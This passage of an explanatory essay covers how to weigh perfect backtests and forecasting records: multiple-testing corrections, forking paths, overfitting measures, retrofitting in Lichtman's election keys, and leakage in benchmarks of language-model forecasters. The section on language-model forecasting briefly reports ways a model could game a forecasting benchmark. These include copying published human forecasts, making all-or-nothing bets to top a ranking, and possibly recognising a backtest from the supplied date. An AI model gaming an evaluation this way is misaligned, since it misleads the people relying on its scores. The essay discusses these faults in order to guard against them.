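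Extreme-value methods can work on a single history. Engineers use them to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a river's yearly peaks, but they often have many decades of measurements and a river that behaves much as it did before. An analyst could treat each year's gain on an AI benchmark as a near miss and fit a line to the largest gains. But Jones and colleagues took their ten highest scores from at least 100, while ten years of AI progress provide only ten yearly gains in total.

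A jump is also likely to violate the assumption that the sample is representative. If it comes from a new training method, earlier gains from other methods may be no more informative about it than the 44 ordinary prompts were about the attacks. Abilities that small models lack altogether pose a similar problem. Jones and colleagues could at least measure their errors by comparing many forecasts with tens of thousands of further queries, but someone extrapolating to a one-off jump has no further histories to compare.

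## How does trying many models produce a perfect backtest?

The rule with five correct answers earned its 68% on the assumption that nobody had chosen it for its record. Suppose instead that the analyst wrote 20 rules, tested them all on the same five questions and reported one that got everything right. A worthless rule has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect record. If all 20 are worthless and independent of one another, the chance that at least one is perfect is

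1 − (31/32)^20 ≈ 47%.

So the analyst had a 47% chance of finding a perfect rule even if none of the 20 had any skill. Including a skilled rule would raise that chance to at most 100%, so the Bayes factor for "the analyst found a perfect rule" is at most 1/0.47, or 2.1. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that the 20 included a skilled rule should raise it to 19% at most.

The true figure is lower still. If a skilled rule is right 90% of the time, as before, it often misses at least one question, and the 10% rises only to 15%. The analyst may also have reported a worthless rule that happened to be perfect, even though a skilled one was among those tried. Allowing for that, the chance that the reported rule is skilled is about 9%.

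| Rules tried | Chance that a worthless one is perfect on 5 questions | 10% belief rises to at most | Chance that a worthless one is perfect on 10 questions | 10% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 78% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 5 | 15% | 43% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 20 | 47% | 19% | 2% | 85% |
| 100 | 96% | 10% | 9% | 54% |

A longer record is a good defense. Each extra question halves a worthless rule's chance of being perfect, which roughly offsets doubling the number of rules. With ten questions, the analyst would need to try 650 worthless rules, instead of 20, to have a 47% chance that at least one would be perfect.

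The 10% is now the probability that the batch contains a skilled rule, whereas before it was the probability that one particular rule was skilled. A reader who thought each of the 20 rules separately had a 10% chance of being skilled should still give the one with the perfect backtest 68%, however many others the analyst tried. But that reader expects an average of two skilled rules in every batch of 20, which is optimistic when the analyst can produce rules just by changing a setting.

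An old swindle uses the same arithmetic. A manager emails a stock-market forecast to 3,200 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The manager then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the trick with the rest. After five months, 100 people have seen five correct forecasts and may be ready to hand over their savings. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, compare this to publishing a successful backtest without mentioning the failed ones, though they think most analysts who do so sincerely believe their results.

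### Rules that resemble one another

An analyst's 20 rules are rarely independent, because most are variations on a few ideas. If all 20 always gave the same answers, they would amount to one rule, and the reader could go back to 68%. If they came in four groups of five identical rules, the chance that at least one worthless rule had a perfect record would be 12%, and the 10% could rise to as much as 48%.

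A perfect backtest is more likely to arise by luck when the rules being tried tend to disagree. Five yes-or-no questions have only 32 possible sequences of answers, so an analyst with one rule for each sequence is certain to have a rule that gets all five right. The email swindle works this way. The chance of a lucky perfect score depends on how many different sets of answers the analyst could have chosen from, and the number of rules is only a rough guide to that.

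### Forking paths in a single analysis

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this problem can arise even when an analyst has tested only one rule, if the analyst's choices depended on the data. The title refers to the many reasonable choices an analyst could have made differently, each of which might have changed the result.

"The Garden of Forking Paths" distinguishes researchers who run many tests and report the best from those who run one test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken think the second kind is much more common, and that these researchers, when criticized, believe they are being accused of running many tests and reporting the best.

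One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a 2013 psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they had set out to test exactly this hypothesis, based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken believe them, but the hypothesis didn't specify whether to combine red with pink, which women to exclude, or which days to compare. If only pink had shown an effect, a paper about pink alone would have seemed just as natural. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. A study of fertility and voting, published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Both studies found statistically significant results.

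Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value is a claim about data that nobody saw. It gives the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, so calculating it requires knowing what the researchers would have done with other data. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, adds that for this reason even a full count of the analyses performed is not enough.

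A Bayes factor based on a perfect backtest has the same weakness, because it depends on the probability that an analyst with a worthless idea would have ended up with a perfect record. Suppose the idea is that jumps follow surges in spending on computing power. To turn it into a rule, the analyst has to choose between total spending and spending on the largest model, between a one-year and a two-year surge, and so on. Five such either-or choices give 32 possible rules. If each rule's answers were independent coin flips, there would be a 64% chance that at least one rule got all five questions right. An analyst who knows the outcomes, and makes each choice in the way that seems to fit them better, may arrive at the perfect rule while testing only one. The analyst's chance of a perfect record is at most 64% here, since someone guided by common sense will often miss the best combination. Forecasters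 who extend AI trends make similar choices about the shape of the curve and the year it starts.

Gelman and Loken consider two defenses. Researchers may insist that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like, which Gelman and Loken find implausible unless the researchers registered their plan in advance. Or researchers may agree that different data would have led to a different analysis, but say that a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but point out that these researchers can no longer rely on the p-value. The result then has to be weighed against how plausible the effect was to begin with.

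### White's reality check

Economists have a test for the case where the analyst kept all the models. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, asks whether the best of many forecasting models is really better than a simple benchmark, given that someone picked it for being the best. The test works as follows:

1. For every model, calculate how much better or worse than the benchmark it did in each period, and average this over the record. Note the best average.
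2. Build an artificial record by drawing periods at random from the real one, with repeats. Draw them in short runs, so that neighboring periods tend to stay together, and use the same draw for every model.
3. Calculate each model's average on the artificial record and subtract its average on the real one. This removes any real advantage and leaves only luck. Note the best of these differences.
4. Repeat 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial records on which the best difference was at least as large as the best average in the real record.

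Every model is scored against the same artificial record, so two models that make nearly the same forecasts will score well by chance at the same time, and the test will hardly penalize the analyst for trying both.

White tried the reality check on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He built 3,654 models, one for each combination of three indicators from a set of 29 that traders use. Over 758 trading days from 1991 to 1994, the best model correctly predicted whether the market would rise or fall 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a benchmark based on average past returns. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036, which most researchers would consider strong evidence. The reality check gave a p-value of 0.20, which is no reason to think the model worked.

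If the 3,654 models had been independent, about 13 worthless ones would have done this well by chance. The models overlapped heavily, so the correction was much milder. The p-value of 0.20 is about what trying 63 independent models would produce. White also added the models one at a time and found that the p-value rose slowly, so a wide search does not necessarily hide a model that really works. But the test needs a record long enough to resample, and five yes-or-no questions are far too few.

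### The expected best of N worthless strategies

Bailey and colleagues ask how good the best of N worthless trading strategies will look. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Measured over y years, its yearly Sharpe ratio will be scattered around zero in roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√y. The expected best of N independent ones is approximately

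E_N / √y, where E_N = (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN)).

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. For ten strategies, E_N is about 1.57. An analyst who tries ten worthless strategies on one year of data should therefore expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of about that size, which is above the 1 that many investors would be pleased with.

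Setting the expected best equal to some target and solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

y = (E_N / target)², which is always less than 2 ln(N) / target².

Bailey and colleagues calculate that, with a target Sharpe ratio of 1, an analyst with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent strategies. This matches the formula, since E_45 is 2.24 and its square is 5.0. Their claim that anyone who tries more is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is too strong. The best of 45 strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, but the chance that it reaches 1 is only about 44%. It takes about 235 strategies to raise that chance to 95%. A backtest shorter than the minimum length is therefore suspect, but one that just meets it could still easily be luck. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum as necessary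 but not sufficient.

The required length grows slowly with the number of strategies tried, as it did for the yes-or-no rules. Going from 45 strategies to 1,000 raises it from 5 years to just under 11. This slow growth helps a trader with decades of daily prices more than someone with ten yearly observations of AI progress.

Bailey and colleagues showed how easily a search finds patterns in noise by generating 1,000 days of random prices and looking for the best monthly trading rule. They tried 8,800 combinations of the day of the month to buy or sell, how long to hold, how large a loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% probability that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero. If the 8,800 combinations had been independent, the formula would have predicted a best Sharpe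 ratio of about 1.9. Many of them made nearly the same trades, so the best result was roughly what one would expect from 100 independent strategies.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another way to judge a search is to check whether the strategy that does best on one part of the record also does well on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, start with a table that has a row for each day and a column for each strategy the analyst tried. They cut the rows into 16 equal blocks and choose eight as in-sample data, leaving the other eight out of sample. They then find the strategy with the best in-sample result and look up its rank among all the strategies on the other eight blocks. They repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which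 the in-sample winner falls below the median out of sample.

If past success doesn't predict future success, the rule that did best on one part of the data should fall below the median on the rest about half the time. For the 8,800 trading rules tested on random prices, this probability of overfitting was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then made a second series of random prices with a real pattern in it, by raising the average return on the first five days of each month. The best rule for this series had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from pure noise, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%.

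The method uses every part of the record both to choose strategies and to test them. Bailey and colleagues prefer this to holding back a single stretch of data, which may be lucky and which the analyst may already have seen. But Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, note that it applies only when choosing among several strategies. If all the strategies are equally good, the chosen one will often score below the median in testing even though they all work. An analyst can also make the figure look better by adding strategies that are bound to fail, since the winner will then easily beat the median. And splitting up past data can't show that the future will be different, which is a serious limitation for anyone forecasting a jump.

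### When nobody counted the trials

The usual objection to these corrections is that they need information readers don't have. Bailey and colleagues themselves say that published backtests almost never report the number of trials. Even the analyst may not know the number, because some ideas were dropped after a glance at a chart. A known count may still greatly overstate the extent of the search, because the trials are highly correlated.

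Correlation between trials is the easier problem, provided that someone kept the results. White's test allows for it automatically. Users of the expected-maximum formula can replace the number of trials with an estimate of how many independent trials they amount to. Bailey and colleagues suggest making this estimate with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding how many separate patterns underlie a set of correlated measurements. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) describes a commercial product that combines such an estimate with other checks, including the probability of overfitting, in a single score. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real advantage above one without it 99% of the time. In a pre-registered test on real market data, it had no significant relationship with later performance. Santoni and colleagues note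 that few of the strategies in that test had any advantage left to detect, so the result is weak evidence against the score, but it gives no reason to rely on the score either.

If nobody counted the models tried, it may be possible to model the analyst's behavior instead. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) imagine a researcher whose strategy is sound but whose backtest falls short of their investment firm's requirements. The researcher keeps making small changes until the backtest is good enough, and each change improves only the fit to past noise. For typical strategies, Rej and colleagues find that the backtest will look about twice as good as the strategy's later performance, which they say matches their own experience and the industry's rule of thumb. But their model assumes that the strategy was sound, so halving a backtest result can't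 show whether a strategy was worthless.

Readers can also check how models with settings similar to the winner's performed. Sun and Lyuu tested a common trading rule with many different settings. On random prices, where no setting could be profitable on average, the Sharpe ratio jumped between neighboring settings, and the best setting had no other good ones around it. On prices with a real pattern, the ratio changed smoothly, and the settings around the best one also did well. A winner whose neighbors do poorly is therefore a warning sign, and readers can spot it without knowing how many settings the analyst tried.

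Bailey and colleagues suggest requiring a record so long that nobody could feasibly fake it by searching through many rules. On yes-or-no questions, 20 correct answers in a row don't rule out a computer search, because there is a 61% chance that at least one of a million independent worthless rules would get all 20 right. For 30 in a row, the chance is 0.1%. A perfect record on five questions is too short to pass any test of this kind.

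### A search that logged every trial

When software does the searching, it can record how many models it tries, so nobody has to guess the number. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 invent trading strategies for large American stocks. The model could use only a fixed set of components, none of which used future prices, and the system recorded every strategy it tested. The search used data from 2017 to 2021, and data from 2022 to 2025 stayed hidden until the search ended.

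After 102 recorded trials, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. Gencay used the expected-maximum formula and the spread observed among the trials to calculate that luck alone should have produced a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.21. The strategy beat this, but with 86% confidence, below the 95% that Gencay required. On the hidden data, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over the four years, while holding all the stocks earned 40.8%. A second search used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, and its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, which fell to −0.33 on the hidden data.

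The probability of overfitting was not a useful warning in the GPT-4.1 search. It was only 1%, because most of the other strategies lost money and the winner could stay above the median while earning almost nothing. The measure was more useful in another search, over 39 funds that held stocks, bonds, gold and other assets. It was 80% before Gencay opened the hidden data, and the chosen strategy then lost 21%.

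Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 35, and it easily passed the corrections for trying many strategies, because they don't account for backtests that use future data.

These results don't prove that the strategies were worthless, because four years is a short test. The 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio of 0.18 runs from −0.80 to 1.14, and Gencay calculates that confirming a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 takes about eleven years of new data. In five shorter searches, each with 18 trials, the best strategy made money on the hidden data every time but still failed the correction. The procedure doesn't reject everything, though. With nine years of hidden data on the 39 funds, simply holding the funds passed, but no strategy the language model had found did.

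## What if the model or the test was adjusted after the outcomes were known?

Retrofitting means adjusting the model, its inputs or its definition of success after seeing the outcomes, and it can produce a perfect record without luck. Corrections for trying many strategies estimate only how often luck would produce a good record, so they didn't catch the strategy that Gencay planted.

Suppose the analyst with the rule about capability jumps knew all five answers and kept rewriting the rule until it got them right. The rule would end up with a perfect record whether it was skilled or worthless, so the Bayes factor is 1. A reader who began with a 10% belief in the rule should stay at 10%, whereas the same five answers in a fair test raised that belief to 68%.

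Readers can usually only suspect that a rule was adjusted after the outcomes were known. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analyst would have repaired a rule that missed a question. A worthless rule then ends up perfect with probability 1/32 + (31/32 × 0.1), or 13%, and a skilled one with probability 0.59 + (0.41 × 0.1), or 63%. The Bayes factor falls from 19 to 4.9, so a 10% prior probability that the rule is skilled rises only to 35%.

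A longer record is a good defense against a search through many rules, but it doesn't help when an analyst can repair a rule after seeing the outcomes. In a fair test, ten correct answers out of ten would raise the initial 10% probability to 98%. With the same 10% chance of repair, they raise it to 31%, slightly less than five out of five would, because an analyst who knows the outcomes can repair a rule on ten questions as easily as on five.

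### How outcomes get into a test

The most obvious adjustment is tuning, in which an analyst changes a threshold or adds a variable until the model matches the known cases. Mind Matters' *P-Hacking* (2024) accuses the political scientist Helmut Norpoth of tuning his Primary Model of presidential elections to give near-perfect "predictions" of elections that had already happened.

An analyst can also leave the model unchanged but test it on data that nobody had at the time. In 2002, the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A stock-picking rule tested on the corrected figures might appear to detect trouble in 2000, even though investors then had only the original ones. AI benchmarks could cause the same problem if their maintainers fixed faulty questions and rescored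 older models.

Redefining the event is harder to notice. If the rule about jumps missed one question, the analyst could turn the miss into a hit by lowering the margin that counts as a jump. An analyst who can do this once needs only four correct answers out of five. A worthless rule gets at least four 19% of the time and a skilled one 92% of the time, so the Bayes factor is again 4.9.

Later knowledge can also affect a backtest when nobody adjusts the model or the test. An analyst who builds a backtest in 2026 knows that language models became important, so they will probably test a rule about language models rather than, say, expert systems. Someone choosing a subject in 2015 might well have picked a different one.

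### The Keys to the White House

Until 2024, Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, had the most famous perfect record in election forecasting. That record includes both old elections used to build the method and live forecasts.

Lichtman developed the method with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian seismologist who used pattern recognition to predict earthquakes. Their paper *Pattern recognition applied to presidential elections in the United States, 1860-1980* (Lichtman and Keilis-Borok, 1981) concluded that the outcomes followed regular patterns that a few common-sense facts could describe. *Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections* (Flinn, 1984), by a colleague of Keilis-Borok, explained the procedure. For each yes-or-no question about the country, Lichtman and Keilis-Borok compared how often the answer was yes when the party in the White House won and when it lost. They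 used the question if the two rates differed by at least ten percentage points. To forecast an election, they counted the answers that favored the challenger and compared that count with the counts from past wins and defeats.

The original version had 12 questions, which Lichtman later revised into 13 "keys". Each key is a statement, such as that the economy is not in recession or that the challenger is not charismatic. If six or more are false, the model predicts that the party in the White House will lose.

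*The 13 Keys to the White House* (2008), an article from the operations research society INFORMS, reports that the algorithm picked its 13 questions from nearly 200 candidates, using the 30 elections from 1860 to 1976. With that many candidates, a close fit is almost guaranteed. If the answers to all 200 had been independent coin flips, counting the answers to the best 13 would typically have sorted 28 or 29 of the 30 elections correctly. The real questions are more believable than coin flips because they are sensible, since a recession plausibly does hurt the party in power, and not because they fit past elections.

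Lichtman and Keilis-Borok also ran a stricter test, forecasting each election from the ones before it. According to Flinn, the forecasts were wrong for 1908, undecided for 1912 and right for the rest. This is better evidence, but they had chosen the questions using the whole period. They also answered them knowing who had won, which matters for a question like whether a candidate was charismatic. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024), a critique by two election modelers, recounts Nate Silver's 2011 objection that calling past winners charismatic makes the keys look more accurate than they are.

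The introduction to Lichtman's 1996 book claimed that the keys accounted for all 34 elections since 1860. Thirty of those elections had been used to choose the keys. Lichtman and Keilis-Borok did the work in 1979 and forecast that Jimmy Carter would lose in 1980, but their paper appeared a year after the election. That leaves three elections with forecasts published in advance: 1984, 1988 and 1992.

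Lichtman's live record includes some impressive forecasts. He predicted Ronald Reagan's reelection in April 1982, when Reagan's approval rating was 43%, and George H. W. Bush's 1988 victory when Michael Dukakis was far ahead in the polls. The record's problems begin with the two elections in which the popular-vote winner lost the presidency.

In 2000, Lichtman forecast that Al Gore would win. Gore won the popular vote but not the presidency, and Lichtman counted the forecast as a success because the keys predict the popular vote. The Postrider accepts this, since Lichtman had already said so in the 1990 and 1996 editions of his book. In 2016, Lichtman forecast that Donald Trump would win. Trump won the presidency but lost the popular vote by 2.1 percentage points, and Lichtman counted that forecast as a success too.

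Lichtman says that in 2016 he predicted only who would win the presidency, because Democrats were winning New York and California by millions of votes, which had made the popular vote irrelevant. He points to a *Washington Post* interview from that September in which he forecast a Trump victory and did not mention the popular vote. He adds that he also predicted Trump's impeachment, which would make no sense if he had expected Trump to win only the popular vote. Several political scientists credited him with a correct forecast. He concedes that someone could argue that if he was right about 2016, he was wrong about 2000, but he maintains that Gore was the rightful winner in Florida, citing a report he wrote for the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2001.

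The documents from 2016 don't support the claim that Lichtman had changed the definition before the election. INFORMS's *Who holds the keys to the White House?* (2016), published that July, treated the keys as a forecast of the popular vote. In October, Lichtman wrote in the journal *Social Education* that the keys forecast who wins the popular vote, not how individual states' electoral votes will fall. He says he finished that article before the interview, which The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* (2024) dates to September 21. The Postrider also reports that the journal received the article on September 22 and that Lichtman checked the proofs on October 3. A journal editor supplied those last two dates but later deferred to Lichtman's own account. PBS reported after the election that he had predicted a Trump victory in both the popular vote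 and the election. American University's *Historian's Prediction* (2016) now carries a correction saying that the keys predict the winner and not the popular vote, but it still lists "Al Gore's popular vote victory in 2000" among their successes.

Lichtman may have changed his mind in September 2016 without telling anyone. But the change has to count as retrofitting, because nobody reading the record can distinguish an unannounced change from one made after the votes were counted.

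In 2024, Lichtman judged only four keys false and forecast that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost both the popular vote and the presidency. Lichtman attributed the miss to unprecedented events, including the Democrats' public attacks on their own president and the spread of disinformation. If such explanations excused a miss, hardly any result could count against the keys.

| What counts as a correct forecast | 1984–2020 | 1984–2024 |
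|---|---|---|
| The popular-vote winner | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| The next president | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Either one, chosen afterwards | 10 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Only elections where the two agree | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 |

So the perfect record up to 2020 depended on switching definitions of winning. In both 2000 and 2016, a forecast of victory for either major party would have been right under one of the two definitions, so neither election provides evidence if the forecaster chooses the definition afterwards.

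If a skilled method is right 90% of the time, each hit multiplies the odds that a method is skilled rather than guessing at random by 1.8, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2. Ten out of ten would give a Bayes factor of 357, but nine out of eleven gives only 8, which would raise a 10% belief that the method is skilled to 47%. Against a rival method that is right 80% of the time, nine out of eleven gives a factor of 0.7, slightly favoring the rival. Lars Emerson and Michael Lovito of The Postrider have noted that a simple rival, picking whoever led the polls, would have been right in nine of the ten elections from 1984 to 2020. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Lichtman, who made some of his forecasts two years or more before the election.

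### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gets more support from predicting data than from being built to fit them, which they call accommodation. John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, the date when someone thought of a theory doesn't affect how strongly the data support it. Lichtman's keys, for example, would match the result of the 1932 election just as closely if he had written them in 1931.

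In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), Patrick Maher compares two people who predict a coin toss. The first watches 99 tosses, then writes down a theory that lists all 99 results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. We have no reason to believe that prediction. The second writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. We should now be very confident about the hundredth. The theory and the data are the same in both cases, but Maher argues that the second person's 99 successful predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method for predicting tosses.

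The philosopher Roger White (not the economist behind the reality check) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation* (2003). If theorists design a theory to fit some data, the design explains the fit, and we needn't suppose that they are good at finding true theories. We need another explanation if they didn't use the data, and a natural one is that they are reliable.

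On both accounts, a successful prediction is evidence of how good the theorist's method is, so a reader who could inspect the method directly might not need it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober develop this point in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They compare Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, with Annie Accommodator, who uses all of it. If we know only that both theories fit, we should prefer Penny's. Annie may have overfitted, making her theory so flexible that it follows the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Penny could have overfitted too, but then her theory would probably have failed on the data she held back.

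This advantage disappears if we know that Annie guarded against overfitting. She might have used the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by

log L − k,

where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data and k is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. Annie's theory may then be better than Penny's, because she learned from more data. Hitchcock and Sober therefore regard accommodation as a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

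For backtests, the penalty covers only the parameters inside the final model. It doesn't cover the 187 or so questions that didn't become keys, or a change in what counts as a correct forecast. Readers need the model's full history to judge how much freedom its builder had, and without it they have to rely on live forecasts.

Old data can support a theory as strongly as new data if the outcomes didn't influence the theory, the test or the decision to report the result. The probability of the record under each hypothesis is then the same as for a live forecast, so the Bayes factor is the same too. A rule about AI progress published in 2015 could get full credit for the years 2016 to 2025 even if nobody tested it until 2026, as long as the tester didn't pick it from many old rules because it worked.

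Old data can also count for a lot when a theory leaves no room for adjustment. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by an amount later measured at 43 arcseconds per century. In 1915, Albert Einstein derived this figure from general relativity, which had no constant he could adjust to produce it. He already knew the figure, and he had abandoned an earlier version of the theory partly because it gave 18 arcseconds. So the old data influenced which theory he kept, but he had very few candidates to choose from.

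### Language models that may know the answer

When the forecaster is a language model, outcomes can enter the test through its training data, its search results or the questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues found examples of each. A Google search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Another search, restricted to the first nine months of 2024, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Filtering out pages with later information wouldn't fix the "wuhan" search, because the pages may be old while their ranking reflects what became important afterwards.

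A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They note that this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting.

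Questions written after the fact can reveal their answers because news reports cover what happened more than what didn't. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set.

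Paleka and colleagues also describe faults in scoring that would remain even if nothing leaked. A model can match human forecasters by copying their published forecasts. It can improve its chance of topping a ranking by betting everything on one outcome of a presidential election, since many other questions depend on it. Average Brier scores, where lower is better, also give little credit for skill at rare events. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions, gets a better score of about 0.10, even though the first forecaster would be much more useful to someone worried about capability jumps.

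These faults make it hard to tell how much of a good score is skill. Paleka and colleagues note that the faults don't prove published results are wrong.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tried to close several of these leaks. In their test, FABench, models answer 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. The models can search an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date, with results ranked without later information. They can also search the live web, but another language model first checks each page for information from after July 1. The reviewing model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't withhold a page just for containing a correct forecast. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 that the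 first had wrongly let through. The system also blocks prediction-market sites so models can't copy the odds.

Wang and colleagues report results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The best of eight models scored 55.0 without search. With both kinds of search, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4, and its squared error was about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a 50% forecast, with or without search.

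Comparing the two kinds of search gives a rough limit on leakage. The archive can't contain later information, and searching it alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from using both. Live search scored 0.9 points higher than the archive on average, and some of that difference must come from legitimate pages that the archive lacks. The models' mistakes also suggest that they didn't have access to the outcomes. Industry forecasts implied that Disney's *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, and the models gave this probabilities of 72% to 99%, but it earned $43.1 million.

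On 54 questions with a matching contract on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Many of the markets were tiny, which makes this result less impressive. Half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 in total trades.

FABench doesn't remove every leak. Its builders wrote some of the questions when they could already see the outcomes. Some questions also had deadlines as late as the end of December, although all of them had been settled by mid-September. Those late deadlines give the same kind of clue as the time traveller's question about alien life. The instructions present the outcome as still open, but the software that ran the two GPT-6 models gave them the real date, so they could in principle have worked out that they were being backtested.

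## Can scaling laws predict an ability that smaller models do not show?

Scaling laws have produced some of the most accurate live forecasts in AI, but mainly of training loss. A developer who has trained a series of small models may also want to forecast a larger model's score on a task where the small ones are already improving, or whether it will manage a task on which they all still do no better than chance. A good record of forecasting loss is weak evidence that either of these other forecasts will succeed.

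### Training loss

Under the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, loss heads towards zero as models grow. Most researchers now use a version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is again the loss and N the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The analyst estimates E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to trained models. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. If α is 0.3, doubling the number of parameters removes 19% of the A/N^α term and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

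OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a live forecast with a similar formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute. OpenAI fitted the formula to models that had used thousands of times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used it to forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate. This is only one success, but an exact number is much harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no question.

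Analysts who fit these formulas sometimes disagree. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that training data should grow as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that it should grow in proportion to N. A model with 100 times as many parameters would need about 30 times as much data under the first rule and 100 times as much under the second. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) describes how later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count and how to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step.

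Li and colleagues then refitted the laws using three collections of training runs, changing one choice at a time. Every choice they examined affected the result. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The estimated best ratio for large training runs was below 18 when they kept only models with ratios of 18 or less, and above 22 when they kept only models with ratios of 22 or more. An analyst who only trains models near a favorite ratio may therefore get a result that appears to confirm it. Leaving out the largest models also changed the estimated best ratio substantially, and changing the starting values for the fitting software could do the same.

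These choices can change the result, and readers can rarely check which ones an analyst made. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 came with analysis code and 17 with the underlying scores or models. Most did not report any meaningful test of the fitted law. Those that did mainly checked it against models a few orders of magnitude larger, which is the right kind of test for extrapolation.

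Some of the instability comes from poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they tried many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but its forecasts were poor, and with 256 its forecasts were accurate.

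They suggest that when no scaling law appears, the likely cause is a fault in the settings, the model or the code. This will often be true, but it is a risky rule for anyone testing whether scaling laws hold, because a researcher who keeps tuning until a law appears will rarely find an exception. Their own test is more convincing because they left the largest models out of the fit.

### Tasks on which small models already improve

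OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It measured each model's pass rate on a problem, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, and found that the average logarithm of the pass rate approximately followed

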